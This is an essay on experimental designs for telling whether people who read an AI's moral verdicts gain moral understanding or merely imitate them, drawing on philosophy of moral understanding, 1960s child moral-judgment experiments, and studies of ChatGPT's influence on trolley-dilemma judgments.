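# Experimental Designs for Telling Moral Understanding from Imitation of AI Verdicts

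## What would count as moral learning from an AI, and what could be mistaken for it

Moral learning from an AI happens when a person reads an AI's moral verdicts, usually with explanations, and afterwards judges right and wrong differently without the AI's help. Opportunities for this are growing. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes people turning to AI systems for advice about jobs, friendships and relationships. Someone who has read many such answers may begin to judge new situations much as the AI would. That person may have gained moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases from the reasons. Or they may be imitating the AI's verdicts, which means giving the answers it gave or would give without grasping the reasons for them.

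Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, argue that being convinced by an AI's reasons can support a person's moral growth, while deferring to the AI can prevent or even reverse it. The two can look identical from the outside, so experimenters need special designs to tell them apart. They can choose new cases where the AI's principle and the case's surface features suggest different verdicts, build errors into the AI's verdicts, test people again weeks later, or ask people for reasons of their own.

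### The hospital and the office

Suppose an AI judges uses of private information, and its stated principle, meaning the general reason it gives for its verdicts, is that people may use information only for purposes its owner agreed to. A learner reads twenty training cases. Ten take place in hospitals. In one, a clinic sells its appointment records to an insurer without asking the patients, and in another, a nurse looks up a neighbour's test results out of curiosity. The owners did not agree in any of these ten cases, and the AI judges them all wrong. The other ten take place in offices. In one, a payroll clerk confirms an employee's salary to a bank because the employee, who wants a mortgage, asked the clerk to. In another, a manager pins up a list of birthdays that everyone on it signed up for. The owners agreed in all ten of these cases, and the AI judges them all acceptable.

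If the learner then answers ten more hospital and office cases of the same two kinds correctly, the experimenter learns almost nothing, because in this training set the setting predicts the verdict exactly as well as consent does. A learner who had learned nothing about consent could get every answer right by noticing whether the story has a hospital in it. Cases that share a setting have surface similarity, meaning that they are alike in features that make no difference under the stated principle.

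Two features with two values each (hospital or office, consent or none) make four kinds of case, and there are sixteen ways to label those four kinds "wrong" or "acceptable". Training settles the verdict for two of the kinds, which leaves four rules that fit every training case.

| Rule the learner may have formed | Hospital, with consent | Office, without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Any use needs the owner's consent (the stated principle) | acceptable | wrong |
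| Hospital uses are wrong, office uses are fine | wrong | acceptable |
| Consent matters in hospitals only | acceptable | acceptable |
| Every use needs consent, and hospital information is off limits even then | wrong | wrong |

The last two rules are plausible, since a thoughtful person might believe that health information is special and that salaries and birthdays are not. Adding more test cases of the trained kinds would not help tell the rules apart, because all four give the same verdicts on them. That requires held-out cases (ones the learner did not see in training) from the two missing kinds. Both kinds are conflict cases, in which the stated principle and surface similarity to the training cases point to opposite verdicts; in match cases they point to the same verdict. Experiments on rule learning have worked out in detail how to build conflict cases well.

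A learner might answer both missing kinds of case as the stated principle requires and still only be reciting a sentence about consent. To know what else to test for, an experimenter needs an account of what moral understanding is.

### Alison Hills's abilities as test items

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding is the most useful here because it lists things a person can do. Let p be a moral verdict and q the reason for it. In the running example, p could be "selling the appointment records was wrong" and q "the patients had not agreed to the sale". In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills says that someone understands why p if she judges that p, judges that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can succeed at six further things, each of which suggests a test item.

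| Ability, after Hills | A test item in the running example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Show the AI's explanation with an irrelevant sentence slipped in, and ask which sentences the verdict depends on |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Take the AI's text away and ask for a written reason; raters look for the missing agreement and give no credit for copied phrases |
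| Draw the conclusion p from q | Say only that the clinic sold the records and the patients had not agreed, and ask for a verdict |
| Draw a similar conclusion p′ from a similar reason q′ | Patients agreed to medical research, and the clinic used their records for advertising. Ask for a verdict |
| Given p, supply the right reason q | Say that the sale was wrong and ask which fact made it so: the records were medical, the clinic made money, or nobody had agreed |
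| Given p′, supply the right reason q′ | Say that the advertising was wrong and ask the learner why |

An ordinary questionnaire, with a story and a choice between "wrong" and "acceptable", covers only the two middle items, which go from reason to verdict. The items that go from verdict to reason reveal a different mistake. A learner who sorts cases by setting will tend to say the sale was wrong because the records were medical, even if her verdicts were good.

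The items also differ in how well they test understanding. A learner could pass everything that concerns p and q themselves by recalling the AI's explanation of that case, so the two items with changed cases provide most of the evidence. Hills quotes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that illustrates this. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but bad at spotting it. He recognises gross instances, and he can sometimes see that the word "sexist" fits a subtler one after someone explains the reasons to him. But he struggles to apply the word to new cases that are less than gross. He would pass a test that only checked whether he could follow explanations.

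In Hills's best-known example, Eleanor hears from her friend Mary that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes this and can repeat the reason, but she doesn't know what to say about fish or about animals kept in better conditions. These experiments are all designed to detect learners like Eleanor who got their verdict and reason from a chatbot instead of a friend.

Hills first set out the list in 2009, when she wrote that she thought each ability was necessary for moral understanding and suspected that together they might be sufficient. A clear failure on any one item therefore counts against understanding, while passing them all is strong but not conclusive evidence for it. Other philosophers would lengthen the list. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, reports a list by Philip Nickel that includes judging whether someone else who makes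 the same moral claim is justified in making it. A tester could check this ability by showing the learner a person who reaches the right verdict about the clinic for a bad reason ("hospitals shouldn't do business with insurers") and seeing whether the learner objects.

It is unclear whether an AI's explanation can produce moral understanding. Hills thinks of moral understanding as close to know-how, like swimming, which people acquire through practice and usually cannot pick up from being told things. If she is right, a group that only reads twenty explanations should do worse on changed cases than a group that has to work through cases itself. Boyd is more hopeful. He thinks another person's words can give understanding when the listener's own background beliefs and thinking play a significant part in connecting the claim to the reason. If he is right, what people gain from the same explanation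 will depend heavily on the beliefs and thinking they already have, and an experimenter who does not test people before training will have trouble telling what the AI added.

### Sliwa's rival account: knowing right from wrong

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) thinks Hills's list is too narrow. She takes the capacity of moral understanding to be the ability to acquire moral knowledge by any route, including reasoning, perception, emotion, imagination, experience, and sometimes even testimony. On her view, understanding why a particular act is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong.

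Sliwa's main counterexample is Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation she meets, because she responds to the features that matter. When asked to justify herself, Julie shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do. She would do badly on half of Hills's items, but Sliwa finds it implausible that she lacks moral understanding. On this view, good explanations are evidence of moral understanding but not part of it. Sliwa adds that the reverse also happens, as with philosophers who reason brilliantly about fairness but miss the gender inequality in front of them.

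An experimenter who agreed with Sliwa would stop counting a poor written explanation as a failure and would assess learners by their verdicts on new cases. These cases would be long, cluttered stories in which the learner has to notice that nobody asked the patients, rather than two-line summaries that state the relevant fact. Sliwa also describes Julie helping a friend by asking questions that bring out what matters. An experimenter could test for this skill by letting learners request more facts before they judge, and recording whether they ask about consent or about the building.

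Dropping explanations from the test, though, makes it depend entirely on the choice of held-out cases. On the original training cases, Julie and the learner who sorts by setting are indistinguishable, since both give correct verdicts and neither can say much about them. If the held-out cases are badly chosen, the imitator will pass as a learner like Julie.

Sliwa distinguishes the capacity for moral understanding from its individual achievements, so a learner who has come to understand why the clinic acted wrongly has one achievement in one area. Evidence for a broader capacity would have to come from other areas, such as cases about borrowing a neighbour's car. Her account also makes understanding a matter of degree. In the farming example, Mary can tell apart many ways in which a farm might be cruel, while Eleanor has only a vague idea that the animals suffer. A corresponding privacy test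 would mix cases in which consent fails in different ways (nobody asked, the owner agreed to something else, the owner agreed under pressure, the owner withdrew) and score how finely a learner distinguishes them.

Participants may also learn something without any help from the AI's explanations. Sliwa discusses George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma, where seeing the prisoner step around a puddle made Orwell realize, without any argument, what was wrong with killing a healthy man. In a privacy experiment, a vivid story about a betrayed patient might teach something by itself, and a researcher who has no group that reads the stories without the explanations will credit the AI with the lesson.

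An obvious objection to Sliwa's account is that it credits people who rely on others' judgment with the ability to know right from wrong. Suppose Sara has very poor moral judgment but excellent advisers, and nearly always acts rightly by deferring to them. Sliwa replies that someone who can't tell good advisers from bad ones has been lucky and doesn't know right from wrong, and that telling them apart takes moral competence of one's own. This reply is fairly persuasive, and it implies that if Sara has learned anything herself, she should notice when her adviser starts giving bad advice. When the adviser is an AI, an unaided test after it is withdrawn would show how much learners can do alone. Secretly making the AI's advice worse while they are still using it would show whether they had been judging that advice.

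### From "it is wrong" to "so I shouldn't"

Hills's list stops at verdicts and reasons. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that this leaves out something basic, namely grasping how a wrong bears on what to do. In his example, a hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine that people desperately need and raise its price. The manager agrees that this would be wrong and can give a sophisticated account of why: nobody could justify the price to the patients who can no longer pay it. But he doesn't see why that should count against doing it.

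Dishaw argues that the manager's failure seems to be one of thought, because he never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price. A second manager, who reaches that conclusion but raises the price anyway because the money is too tempting, has a problem of will. Dishaw uses this comparison to answer the objection that the first manager's understanding is fine and the trouble is his motives.

If Dishaw is right, a test that only asks learners whether an act was wrong is incomplete. It should also ask them what they should do if, for example, they run an office and can easily open the staff's mail, but nobody has agreed to have it read. Researchers can then check whether learners mention the lack of consent when they explain their answer. What people actually do is weaker evidence, because someone can understand that she shouldn't read the mail and still read it. However, Waggoner (2025), in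 *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, describes accounts, such as Laura Callahan's, on which feeling the force of a reason is part of understanding it, and on those accounts conduct would count directly.

Waggoner argues that moral understanding deepens as a person grasps more of the reasons on both sides. Sue and Joe, for example, both conclude correctly that they should invite Sue's ageing mother to live with them. When a friend presses them about the strain on their children, Joe can only repeat that family matters, while Sue can say how much the strain counts and why it doesn't settle the question. Experimenters can test for this depth in a privacy case by telling the learner that the records would have let the clinic warn patients about a faulty implant, and seeing whether the learner weighs this or merely repeats the principle. Waggoner thinks that people like Sue may find it harder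 to act, since they still feel the force of the reasons they have overruled. Experimenters should therefore be wary of treating confidence or speed as signs of learning, because a learner who becomes slower and less sure may have understood more.

### Five other ways to get a good score

Suppose a learner does well on new privacy cases. Moral understanding would explain that, and so would several less impressive things.

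Memory for surface features is the simplest thing that could be mistaken for moral learning. The learner remembers what the training cases looked like, finds the nearest match and repeats its verdict. In a crude version, the learner judges an act wrong because it takes place in a hospital, as the wrong acts in training did. In a more refined version, the learner recalls a particular training story, such as one about a nurse. Conflict cases, where the surface features suggest one verdict and the morally relevant features support another, are a good way to expose this strategy.

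Conflict cases can't rule out a learner who has simply built a mental model of the AI's verdicts. Someone who has worked for years under a strict editor can predict which sentences the editor will cut, including kinds the editor has never seen, while privately thinking the rules absurd. Similarly, a learner may have worked out that the AI always objects when consent is missing. If she takes the question to be what the AI would say, she will get every conflict case right, even if she has no moral opinion about consent. Asking separately for her own verdict and for the AI's probable verdict helps, provided she has views of her own and is willing to report them.

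Obeying the AI's principle without understanding it is probably the hardest case to rule out. Unlike the editor's assistant, this learner does adopt the principle, but she applies it mechanically. Suppose she is Eleanor again. Her verdicts on conflict cases are correct, and her explanations mention consent because the rule does. The difference should appear in cases the rule's wording doesn't settle, such as when the patient is unconscious and can't agree to anything, or when the agreement was on page forty of a form. She would have no basis for judging these cases unless she saw why consent matters. Researchers have studied this kind of obedience mainly by asking people, including children, for their reasons.

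The agreement effect is a shift toward the AI's verdict on a case because the person knows that verdict. It requires no learning, not even of a rule, and it can be just as strong when the AI gives no reasons. In one experiment by Landes and colleagues, with 663 participants, a bare recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma moved people about as far as a recommendation with good reasons did. Patently absurd reasons moved people away from the recommendation. So people did pay attention to the advice, but apparently only enough to check that nothing was badly wrong with it. Withholding the AI's verdict on the test cases removes the effect from those cases.

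If people who read an AI's explanations outperform a verdict-only control, a group that sees the AI's verdicts without its explanations, they may still not have understood the explanations. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that reasoned justifications can also sway moral judgments by making the AI look unbiased and "ethically literate". An explanation that nobody has followed could therefore raise scores by making the AI's principle seem more worth obeying.

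Finally, a demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Twenty explanations about consent make the topic of the study fairly obvious. A cooperative participant will then write "because they didn't consent" under every case, whatever she thinks. This influence comes from the researcher, so it would remain even if she had no respect for the AI. It is a particular problem for written reasons, which are otherwise one of the better ways to detect a learner who sorts cases by setting.

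### Whose answers count as right?

Each of these tests needs a scoring key. Using the AI's own verdicts as the key begs the question, because it assumes both that the AI is right and that matching its verdicts is the same as understanding them. Researchers may be tempted to use them anyway because they are free, complete and already in the data.

Scoring learners by the AI's verdicts can rank copying above understanding, as a small addition to the running example shows. Suppose the experimenter adds two training cases in which an office reads its employees' mail without permission and the AI calls this acceptable. These are planted errors, which are systematic mistakes that the experimenter builds into the AI's training verdicts and that the stated principle does not support. Learners then judge all twenty-two cases themselves. If the AI's verdicts are the answer key, a learner who copies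 them gets 22, and so does one who looks only at the setting. A learner who understands the point about consent and applies it consistently gets 20. If the stated principle is the key, the learner who understood gets 22 and the other two get 20.

Park and colleagues show that verdicts and reasons can vary independently even when nobody has made a mistake. They had 121 people compare three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, they crossed two possible decisions with two values, so that either value could support either decision. For example, a parent who puts family first could read that the extra income is a way of caring for the children. When choosing an adviser, participants most often picked the one that shared their values but reached the opposite decision (40% of selections). The study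 measured preferences, not learning, but it does mean that a person may accept an AI's verdict and reject its reasons, or the reverse. Agreement scores record only the verdict, so they can't show whether a person shares the AI's reasons.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers focus primarily on whether the models match human judgments in carefully curated scenarios. They think this may be inadequate for judging moral reasoning. The same problem arises when people's moral reasoning is judged by whether they match an AI's verdicts.

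In arithmetic, an experimenter could replace the AI's answer key by looking up the correct answers. But ethics, as Hills points out, has no accredited or universally recognised experts, and people disagree a great deal. Experimenters can use four substitutes for the AI's key, which measure different things.

The stated principle is the most practical standard. The experimenter can write down before the study which verdict follows from it in each test case, and it distinguishes people who learned the reason from those who learned only the pattern. But the principle might be false. Hills holds that one can understand why an act is wrong only if it is wrong, so a perfect score against a bad principle would show that someone understood the principle but would not show moral understanding. A learner who applied the principle only out of obedience would also get a perfect score.

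Scoring people by a principle they endorse avoids imposing the AI's morality on them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) discusses this standard for AI moral assistants, which spares the designer from choosing between moral systems but risks creating an echo chamber. Tests of learners carry the same risk. A participant who sincerely believes that hospitals may never use patient records for anything, and judges accordingly, would score perfectly without having learned anything. Timing also matters, because if the experimenter asks for the principle after training, many people will repeat the AI's.

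A third option is to use only cases on which informed people agree, such as a clinic that publishes a patient's diagnosis after the patient refused permission, so that few would dispute the answer key. But these cases tend to be the glaring ones, which Peter handles well. Most participants will get them right before training starts, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Informed people can also agree on a verdict for different reasons.

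An experimenter can test internal consistency without an answer key of correct moral verdicts, by checking whether a learner gives the same verdict to cases that differ only in features the learner has called irrelevant. The test is weak alone, because a learner who condemns every case set in a hospital can still be consistent. It becomes useful when participants also explain their verdicts. If a participant writes that consent is what matters, then clears an office that read its staff's mail without permission, she did not reach that verdict by applying the principle she gave.

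The stated principle seems best for the main score, since the experimenter can fix it in advance and it bears directly on what the AI tried to teach. The other standards are worth reporting separately. Averaging them into a single number would hide cases where a learner does well by one standard and badly by another, which are often the informative ones.

People who disagree with the AI for a reason may still have some moral understanding. Dishaw describes Anna, a journalist about to leave for a war zone, who has to decide whether to tell her family where she is going. She sees that keeping quiet would mean lying, and that telling the truth would make her parents lose sleep. She decides to lie, which Dishaw stipulates is the wrong choice. On an account like Hills's, she does not understand why telling the truth is right, since she doesn't believe that it is. Yet she has seen what matters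 in her situation and has given each consideration some weight. Dishaw concludes that she has partial moral understanding, which seems the natural conclusion.

In the privacy experiment, some learners will disagree with the AI and give good reasons. Suppose a hospital uses patient records without consent to trace people who may have caught a dangerous infection. The AI, following its principle, judges this wrong. One learner disagrees, writing that the patients' lack of consent counts against the hospital but the danger to others outweighs it here. Her answer would be marked wrong under both the AI's answer key and its stated principle, though she has said more about consent than a learner who writes only "wrong, no consent". Disagreement alone deserves no credit, since some people will contradict a machine simply because it is a machine and others will have misread the story. But researchers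 can test a reasoned objection, like any other answer, by removing the infection from the story and leaving everything else unchanged. If the danger to others was her reason, she should now judge the hospital's action wrong.

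## Children who heard an adult's moral verdicts: experiments of 1963 to 1971

In the 1960s several psychologists ran experiments much like those needed to study moral learning from an AI, except that an adult gave the verdicts. A child heard the adult's moral verdicts, sometimes with reasons, and then judged new stories after the adult had left. The children's answers changed, but the psychologists disagreed about whether the children had learned a new way of judging or only copied the adult's.

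The stories followed a pattern set by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose book on children's moral judgment appeared in 1932. *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments* (Utech, 1971) reprints the best-known pair. In the first, John comes down to dinner and opens the dining-room door. The door hits a chair holding a tray of fifteen cups, which he couldn't have known was there, and all the cups break. In the second, Henry climbs on a chair to get jam from the cupboard while his mother is out, and he knocks over one cup, which breaks. Piaget asked children which boy was naughtier, and why.

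Children up to about eight tended to choose John as the naughtier boy, because he broke fifteen cups and Henry broke only one. Older children tended to choose Henry, because he was trying to take jam, while John had broken the cups by accident. Piaget called the first kind of judgment "objective" and the second "subjective", but "judging by damage" and "judging by intention" are clearer names. He thought children moved from one to the other as they escaped the constraint of adults and learned to cooperate with other children as equals, which reorganised how they thought. If so, half an hour with an adult who judges differently shouldn't change a child's judgments much, and certainly shouldn't make a child who already judges by intention go back to judging by damage.

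### Bandura and McDonald's experiment

In 1963, Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald tested Bandura's view that children develop morally by learning from other people. Gürel (2014), in *Sosyal Pekiştireçlerin ve Model Davranışlarının, Çocukların Ahlaki Yargılarının Şekillenmesindeki Etkisi (Bandura Örneği)*, reports that 78 boys and 87 girls aged 5 to 11 took part in the study's various phases. A first test of twelve story items identified 48 children who judged by intention and 36 who judged by damage.

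About two weeks later, these children went through one of three procedures. In two of them, an experimenter read stories alternately to the child and to a woman, the model, who always gave the kind of judgment the child usually did not. The experimenter praised the model's answers in both procedures, but praised the child for agreeing with her in only one. The third procedure had no model, and the experimenter praised the child for any answer that went against the child's usual way of judging. Immediately afterwards, a second experimenter took the child to another room and read more stories, with no model and no praise.

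When the experimenter praised both the child and the model, children who began by judging by damage based about 20% of their answers on intention at first, 45% while they sat with the model, and 53% in the other room. When the experimenter praised only the model, the shares were 22%, 55% and 50%. Children who began by judging by intention also changed their answers. The share they based on damage rose from 15% to 45% with the model and fell to 30% in the other room when both were praised, and rose from 15% to 50% and fell to 25% when only the model was praised. According to Utech, praise without a model produced no significant change.

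Utech says the two groups changed to about the same degree. Gürel's rounded percentages fit that description for the session, but less well for the test that followed in the next room. By then, at least half of the shift toward judging by damage had disappeared, while the shift toward judging by intention had persisted.

### Did the children reason differently?

The psychologist Elliot Turiel thought that Bandura and McDonald had changed what the children said but not how they thought. According to Schleifer's *Moral Judgments of Children* (1971), the criticism was that the procedure encouraged one of two possible answers, that nobody analysed the children's explanations to find the thinking behind them, and that the final test came immediately after the training. Turiel later added that such children may simply go along with the adult to win approval. In the terms used for AI, this would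 be a mixture of agreement effect and demand effect.

Cowan, Langer, Heavenrich and Nathanson repeated the experiment in 1969 with changes that met some of these objections. They worried that the original children were partway between the two ways of judging, since about a fifth of their answers were already the kind the adult model would give. So they included children who clearly judged one way or the other as well as some in between. They tested some children immediately and others after two weeks, and scored the reasons the children gave as well as their choices.

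The results were nearly the same. Adult models shifted children's judgments in both directions, including toward judging by damage, which Cowan and colleagues had not expected. They still thought children shifted more easily toward judging by intention, as Piaget's theory would suggest. Bandura replied that they had based this on looking at a graph, without a statistical test. He also pointed out that the models had influenced children in both directions, at both test times, and in their reasons as well as their verdicts. Very few children in either experiment had judged purely by damage or purely by intention, and Bandura concluded that children learn which standard suits which occasion rather than passing through uniform stages.

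Bandura had the better argument about whether the change lasted, since a child who was only agreeing to please had little reason to keep it up for two weeks. His point about the children's reasons is weaker, because the model in the 1963 experiment explained each verdict, so a child could pick up the explanation along with the answer. A child who says that Henry is naughtier "because he did it on purpose" may have grasped something, or may be repeating a phrase, as Hills's Eleanor does about farming. The child's reasons would be much better evidence of understanding if the model had given no reasons.

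Turiel had tried another approach in 1966, using the six stages of moral reasoning that Lawrence Kohlberg proposed when he extended Piaget's work. An experimenter gave each adolescent arguments from one stage below their own, one stage above, or two stages above. The participants were most likely to adopt the reasoning one stage above their own, and did not tend to skip a stage. If they had only been copying an adult, the distance between stages probably would not have mattered.

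In Bandura and McDonald's experiment, the model always gave a reason with her verdict and the experimenter always praised it, so the results could not show whether the verdict, the reason or the praise had influenced the children. Earl Dworkin separated these in a 1968 dissertation. Girls heard a model who only named the naughtier child, a model whose answers also won praise, or a model who also gave reasons. Reasons worked best, and the gains were still there three weeks later. But Dworkin trained all the girls toward judging by intention, so his experiment could not show whether reasons would have worked as well for a worse standard.

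### Utech's four treatments

David Utech used Dworkin's stories and trained children in both directions. He read ten pairs of stories to 168 children at two Lutheran schools in Chicago. From these children he chose 100, aged 6 to 10, including fifty who judged by intention on at most three pairs and fifty who did so on at least seven.

About ten days later, each child came back for a second session. In four of the five groups a young woman joined them, and Utech explained that he wanted to know what grown-ups thought of such stories. She judged ten pairs and the child judged ten others, taking turns, and her verdicts always went against the child's original way of judging. In one group she only named the naughtier character. In another, Utech also answered her verdicts with "Good" or "A fine answer", and did the same for the child whenever the child's answer followed her standard. In a third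 she gave a reason for each verdict, and a fourth combined her reasons with Utech's approval. The fifth group heard the stories without her. In each group, ten children had started with one way of judging and ten with the other.

In one of her stories, Tony trips while helping a friend build a tower of blocks and knocks the whole tower down. Harry, annoyed that a boy won't play with him, knocks one block off on purpose. If a child judged by damage, the model called Harry naughtier and explained that Tony had been trying to help and hadn't meant to do it. If a child judged by intention, she called Tony naughtier because he had knocked down all the blocks and Harry only one.

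An average of 20 days later, Utech read every child ten new pairs with no model in the room. The table shows the average number of pairs, out of ten, that the children judged by intention at the first test, in the session with the model, and at the last test.

| What the model did | Began by judging by damage | Began by judging by intention |
|---|---|---|
| Gave verdicts only | 1.8, 4.0, 5.2 | 8.8, 6.2, 8.1 |
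| Gave verdicts, with approval | 2.2, 5.2, 4.8 | 8.6, 5.8, 6.5 |
| Gave verdicts and reasons | 1.1, 4.7, 6.3 | 8.9, 7.0, 6.7 |
| Gave verdicts and reasons, with approval | 1.7, 5.7, 8.2 | 8.1, 5.8, 5.3 |

Utech's abstract describes modelling alone as the most effective technique, but his results contradict this. From the first test to the last, children who heard only verdicts moved 3.4 pairs toward intention, while children who also heard reasons moved 5.2, or 6.5 with approval added. In the other direction, verdicts alone produced the smallest shift of the four treatments, 0.7. Utech may have meant that the model, which all four treatments shared, had a larger effect than anything he added to it. That would be a reasonable reading of the results, but it doesn't make modelling alone the best of the four. When he compared the treatments one phase at a time, he found no significant differences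 between them.

The effect of reasons became clearer when Utech combined the groups. Among children who began by judging by damage, those who had heard reasons judged an average of 7.25 of the last ten pairs by intention, compared with 5.0 for those who had heard only verdicts, a statistically significant difference. (Utech's text gives the second figure as 4.5, but the averages in his table and his reported t value of 2.27 both indicate 5.0.) The difference had been much smaller during the session with the model, at 5.2 against 4.6, so testing only while she was present would have missed most of it.

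Approval made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against Turiel's suggestion that children change their answers to win approval, because a stranger's "Good" is a small reward and a child may want to agree with an adult without any prompting. Utech also ran all the sessions himself, so the children gave their final answers to the man who had been there when the model gave hers. Schleifer trained children as young as preschool age to attend to intentions, and found that the effect lasted and carried over to a new experimenter and different materials. His study therefore better guards against children saying what a particular adult wants to hear.

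### Did reasons really fail in the other direction?

Utech found that the adult model's reasons had no significant effect on children who initially judged by intention. He concluded that logical explanations can move a child toward the more mature standard but not away from it, as Piaget would have predicted.

On average, children who heard reasons for judging by damage went from 8.5 pairs judged by intention to 6.0, and those who heard bare verdicts went from 8.7 to 7.3. Reasons went with a larger shift here too. The children who heard no reasons had also recovered about half of what they lost in the session with the model, while those who heard reasons had recovered none of it. With twenty children in each group, this could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't look as if the children ignored the reasons.

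A significant effect in one direction and not in the other isn't enough to show that reasons work in only one direction; a researcher has to compare the two effects directly. At the last test, reasons added 2.25 pairs toward intention and 1.3 pairs toward damage. The difference is just under one pair, with a standard error of about 1.5 pairs, based on the standard deviations in Utech's table. Utech's results are therefore compatible both with reasons helping only toward intention and with reasons helping equally in both directions.

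There is firmer evidence that the children moved further toward intention than away from it. Averaged over the four treatments, children who began by judging by damage shifted by about 4.4 pairs and the others by about 2, although both groups had roughly the same room to move. But that comparison reflects the model's whole influence and doesn't isolate the effect of her reasons. Bandura also explained the difference without assuming any understanding. In his account, parents start rewarding children for considering intentions once they think the children are old enough, so a child who already judges by intention has a history of rewards that counteracts the model's influence, while a child who judges by damage probably doesn't.

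### Training in both directions

The design is still good, even though Utech's data can't support his conclusion. If children treat an explanation as a sign that the adult is confident, or just as more talk to copy, reasons should help about equally whichever standard the adult defends. If a large experiment found that reasons helped when the adult defended one standard but not the other, something about their content must have mattered, because the adult, the stories and the amount of explaining would all have been the same.

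Growing older can't alone account for Utech's results, even though children come to judge by intention as they age. The ten children who began by judging by damage and had no adult model showed no significant change over the same weeks. Utech also tested twenty children who had heard no earlier stories. They judged an average of 5.2 of the last ten pairs by intention, close to the 4.67 averaged by the original 168 children on the first test. Age also can't explain why children who heard reasons did better than those who heard only verdicts, since Utech had assigned them to groups at random.

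Age could still explain why reasons helped more in one direction, if a child who is nearly ready to judge by intention needs only a hint. Many of Utech's children were probably at that point. The Japanese study *子どもの道徳判断の発達と観察学習の効果に関する実験的研究* cites work from the 1970s that puts the shift to judging by intention earlier than Piaget did. However, 22 of the 29 six-year-olds whom Schleifer tested in a Montreal suburb still judged by damage on at least seven of eight pairs. Comparing children of different ages could test this explanation. If reasons only trigger a shift that is about to happen, they should do little for six-year-olds who are far from making it and much more for eight-year-olds who are close. Utech had ten children in each cell, too few to divide by age.

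Experimenters who study AI can avoid most of this problem by using adults, whose moral standards are unlikely to change much on their own in three weeks. In the privacy example, they could first find people who judge by consent and people who judge by setting, then give each group an AI that judges by the other standard. Half of each group would get reasons with the verdicts, and the rest would get only verdicts. Reasons for caring about consent should then change people's judgments more than reasons for distrusting hospitals. Researchers have already compared ChatGPT's advice with and without an argument, but the comparison is more informative when the AI argues for a bad principle as well as a good one.

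A second rival explanation is more troublesome, and would apply to adults too. Reasons can help by telling the learner what to look at. A child who judges by damage may have no idea why the model calls Harry naughtier for one block than Tony for a whole tower, and "He meant to do it" explains her choice. A child who judges by intention needs much less help to see why a model picks Tony, since a tower is obviously more than a block. Utech thought that these children had learned nothing new, and had merely gathered that judging by damage was acceptable here. If this explanation is right, reasons could help more when the model judges by intention, even if all the children were only learning to predict her verdicts.

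The adult model said which character had meant to do harm, but never explained why intent should matter more than the damage done. An experimenter could add a group that is told only how the model judges ("she goes by what they were trying to do") and compare it with a group that hears why intentions matter. The results would suggest that learners had taken in more than a way to predict the model's next answer only if the second group did better.

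Utech's last test couldn't even establish that the children were judging by intention. The stories were new, but as at every earlier stage, the character with the worse intention always did less damage. A child who had noticed that the model always chose whoever broke less could get a perfect score by doing the same, without thinking about intentions. To detect this, Utech would have needed to swap the numbers of cups, so that Henry breaks fifteen while going after the jam and John breaks one by accident. A child judging by either intention or damage would then say Henry is naughtier, but a child who had learned to choose whoever broke less would choose John.

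## ChatGPT's advice with and without an argument

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, as they report in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They then showed each participant in an online experiment one of these answers and one of two well-known dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

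Participants' judgments followed the advice in both dilemmas, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. But the judgments they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. Because the groups were formed at random, they should have started with roughly the same opinions, so many participants apparently underestimated the advice's influence. They thought the other participants were slightly more influenced, estimating that 67% of them would have made the same judgment without advice.

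Every answer in this experiment combined a recommendation with an argument. Participants might have found the argument convincing, or they might have simply followed the recommendation.

### Taking the argument away

To find out, the same researchers ran a second experiment in May 2023, which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) describe in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. The results cover 1,269 people, who all judged the footbridge dilemma. They saw advice that was either for or against pushing the stranger, came with or without an argument, and was credited to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. This 2 × 2 × 2 design produces eight groups. The groups that saw advice without an argument are a verdict-only control.

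The table shows how many people approved of the push when the advice came from ChatGPT.

| ChatGPT's advice | Approval after advice to push | Approval after advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The difference is 11 points smaller in the first row, whereas it would be larger if the arguments had made the advice more influential. This could easily be chance. If people were spread evenly, each group had only about 150 to 170, which gives the 11 points a standard error of about 7. The 95% confidence interval then runs from the argument reducing the advice's influence by 25 points to increasing it by 3, so the data are consistent with the arguments reducing the advice's influence, but not with them increasing it much.

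The version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, reports that people also followed a moral advisor no more readily when the advice came with reasons.

An argument also makes advice longer, and length alone may impress people or make them stop reading. To avoid this, Landes and colleagues kept all their advice about the same length. Their dilemmas were also more ordinary, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger online for $300. The averages they report imply that, on a 100-point scale, people moved about 10 points toward the advice when it gave good reasons and about 7 when it gave none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a small benefit from reasons is still possible, and at least one other experiment found that an AI's reasoning added to its influence.

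### What does the verdict-only control rule out?

People who got ChatGPT's advice without an argument (the second row of the table) moved toward its verdict at least as far as people who got the advice with an argument (the first row). A shift toward an AI's verdict is therefore no evidence that anyone understood its reasons, and the first row alone is not enough to conclude that ChatGPT's arguments taught people something about sacrificing one life for five. The agreement effect is enough to explain the results.

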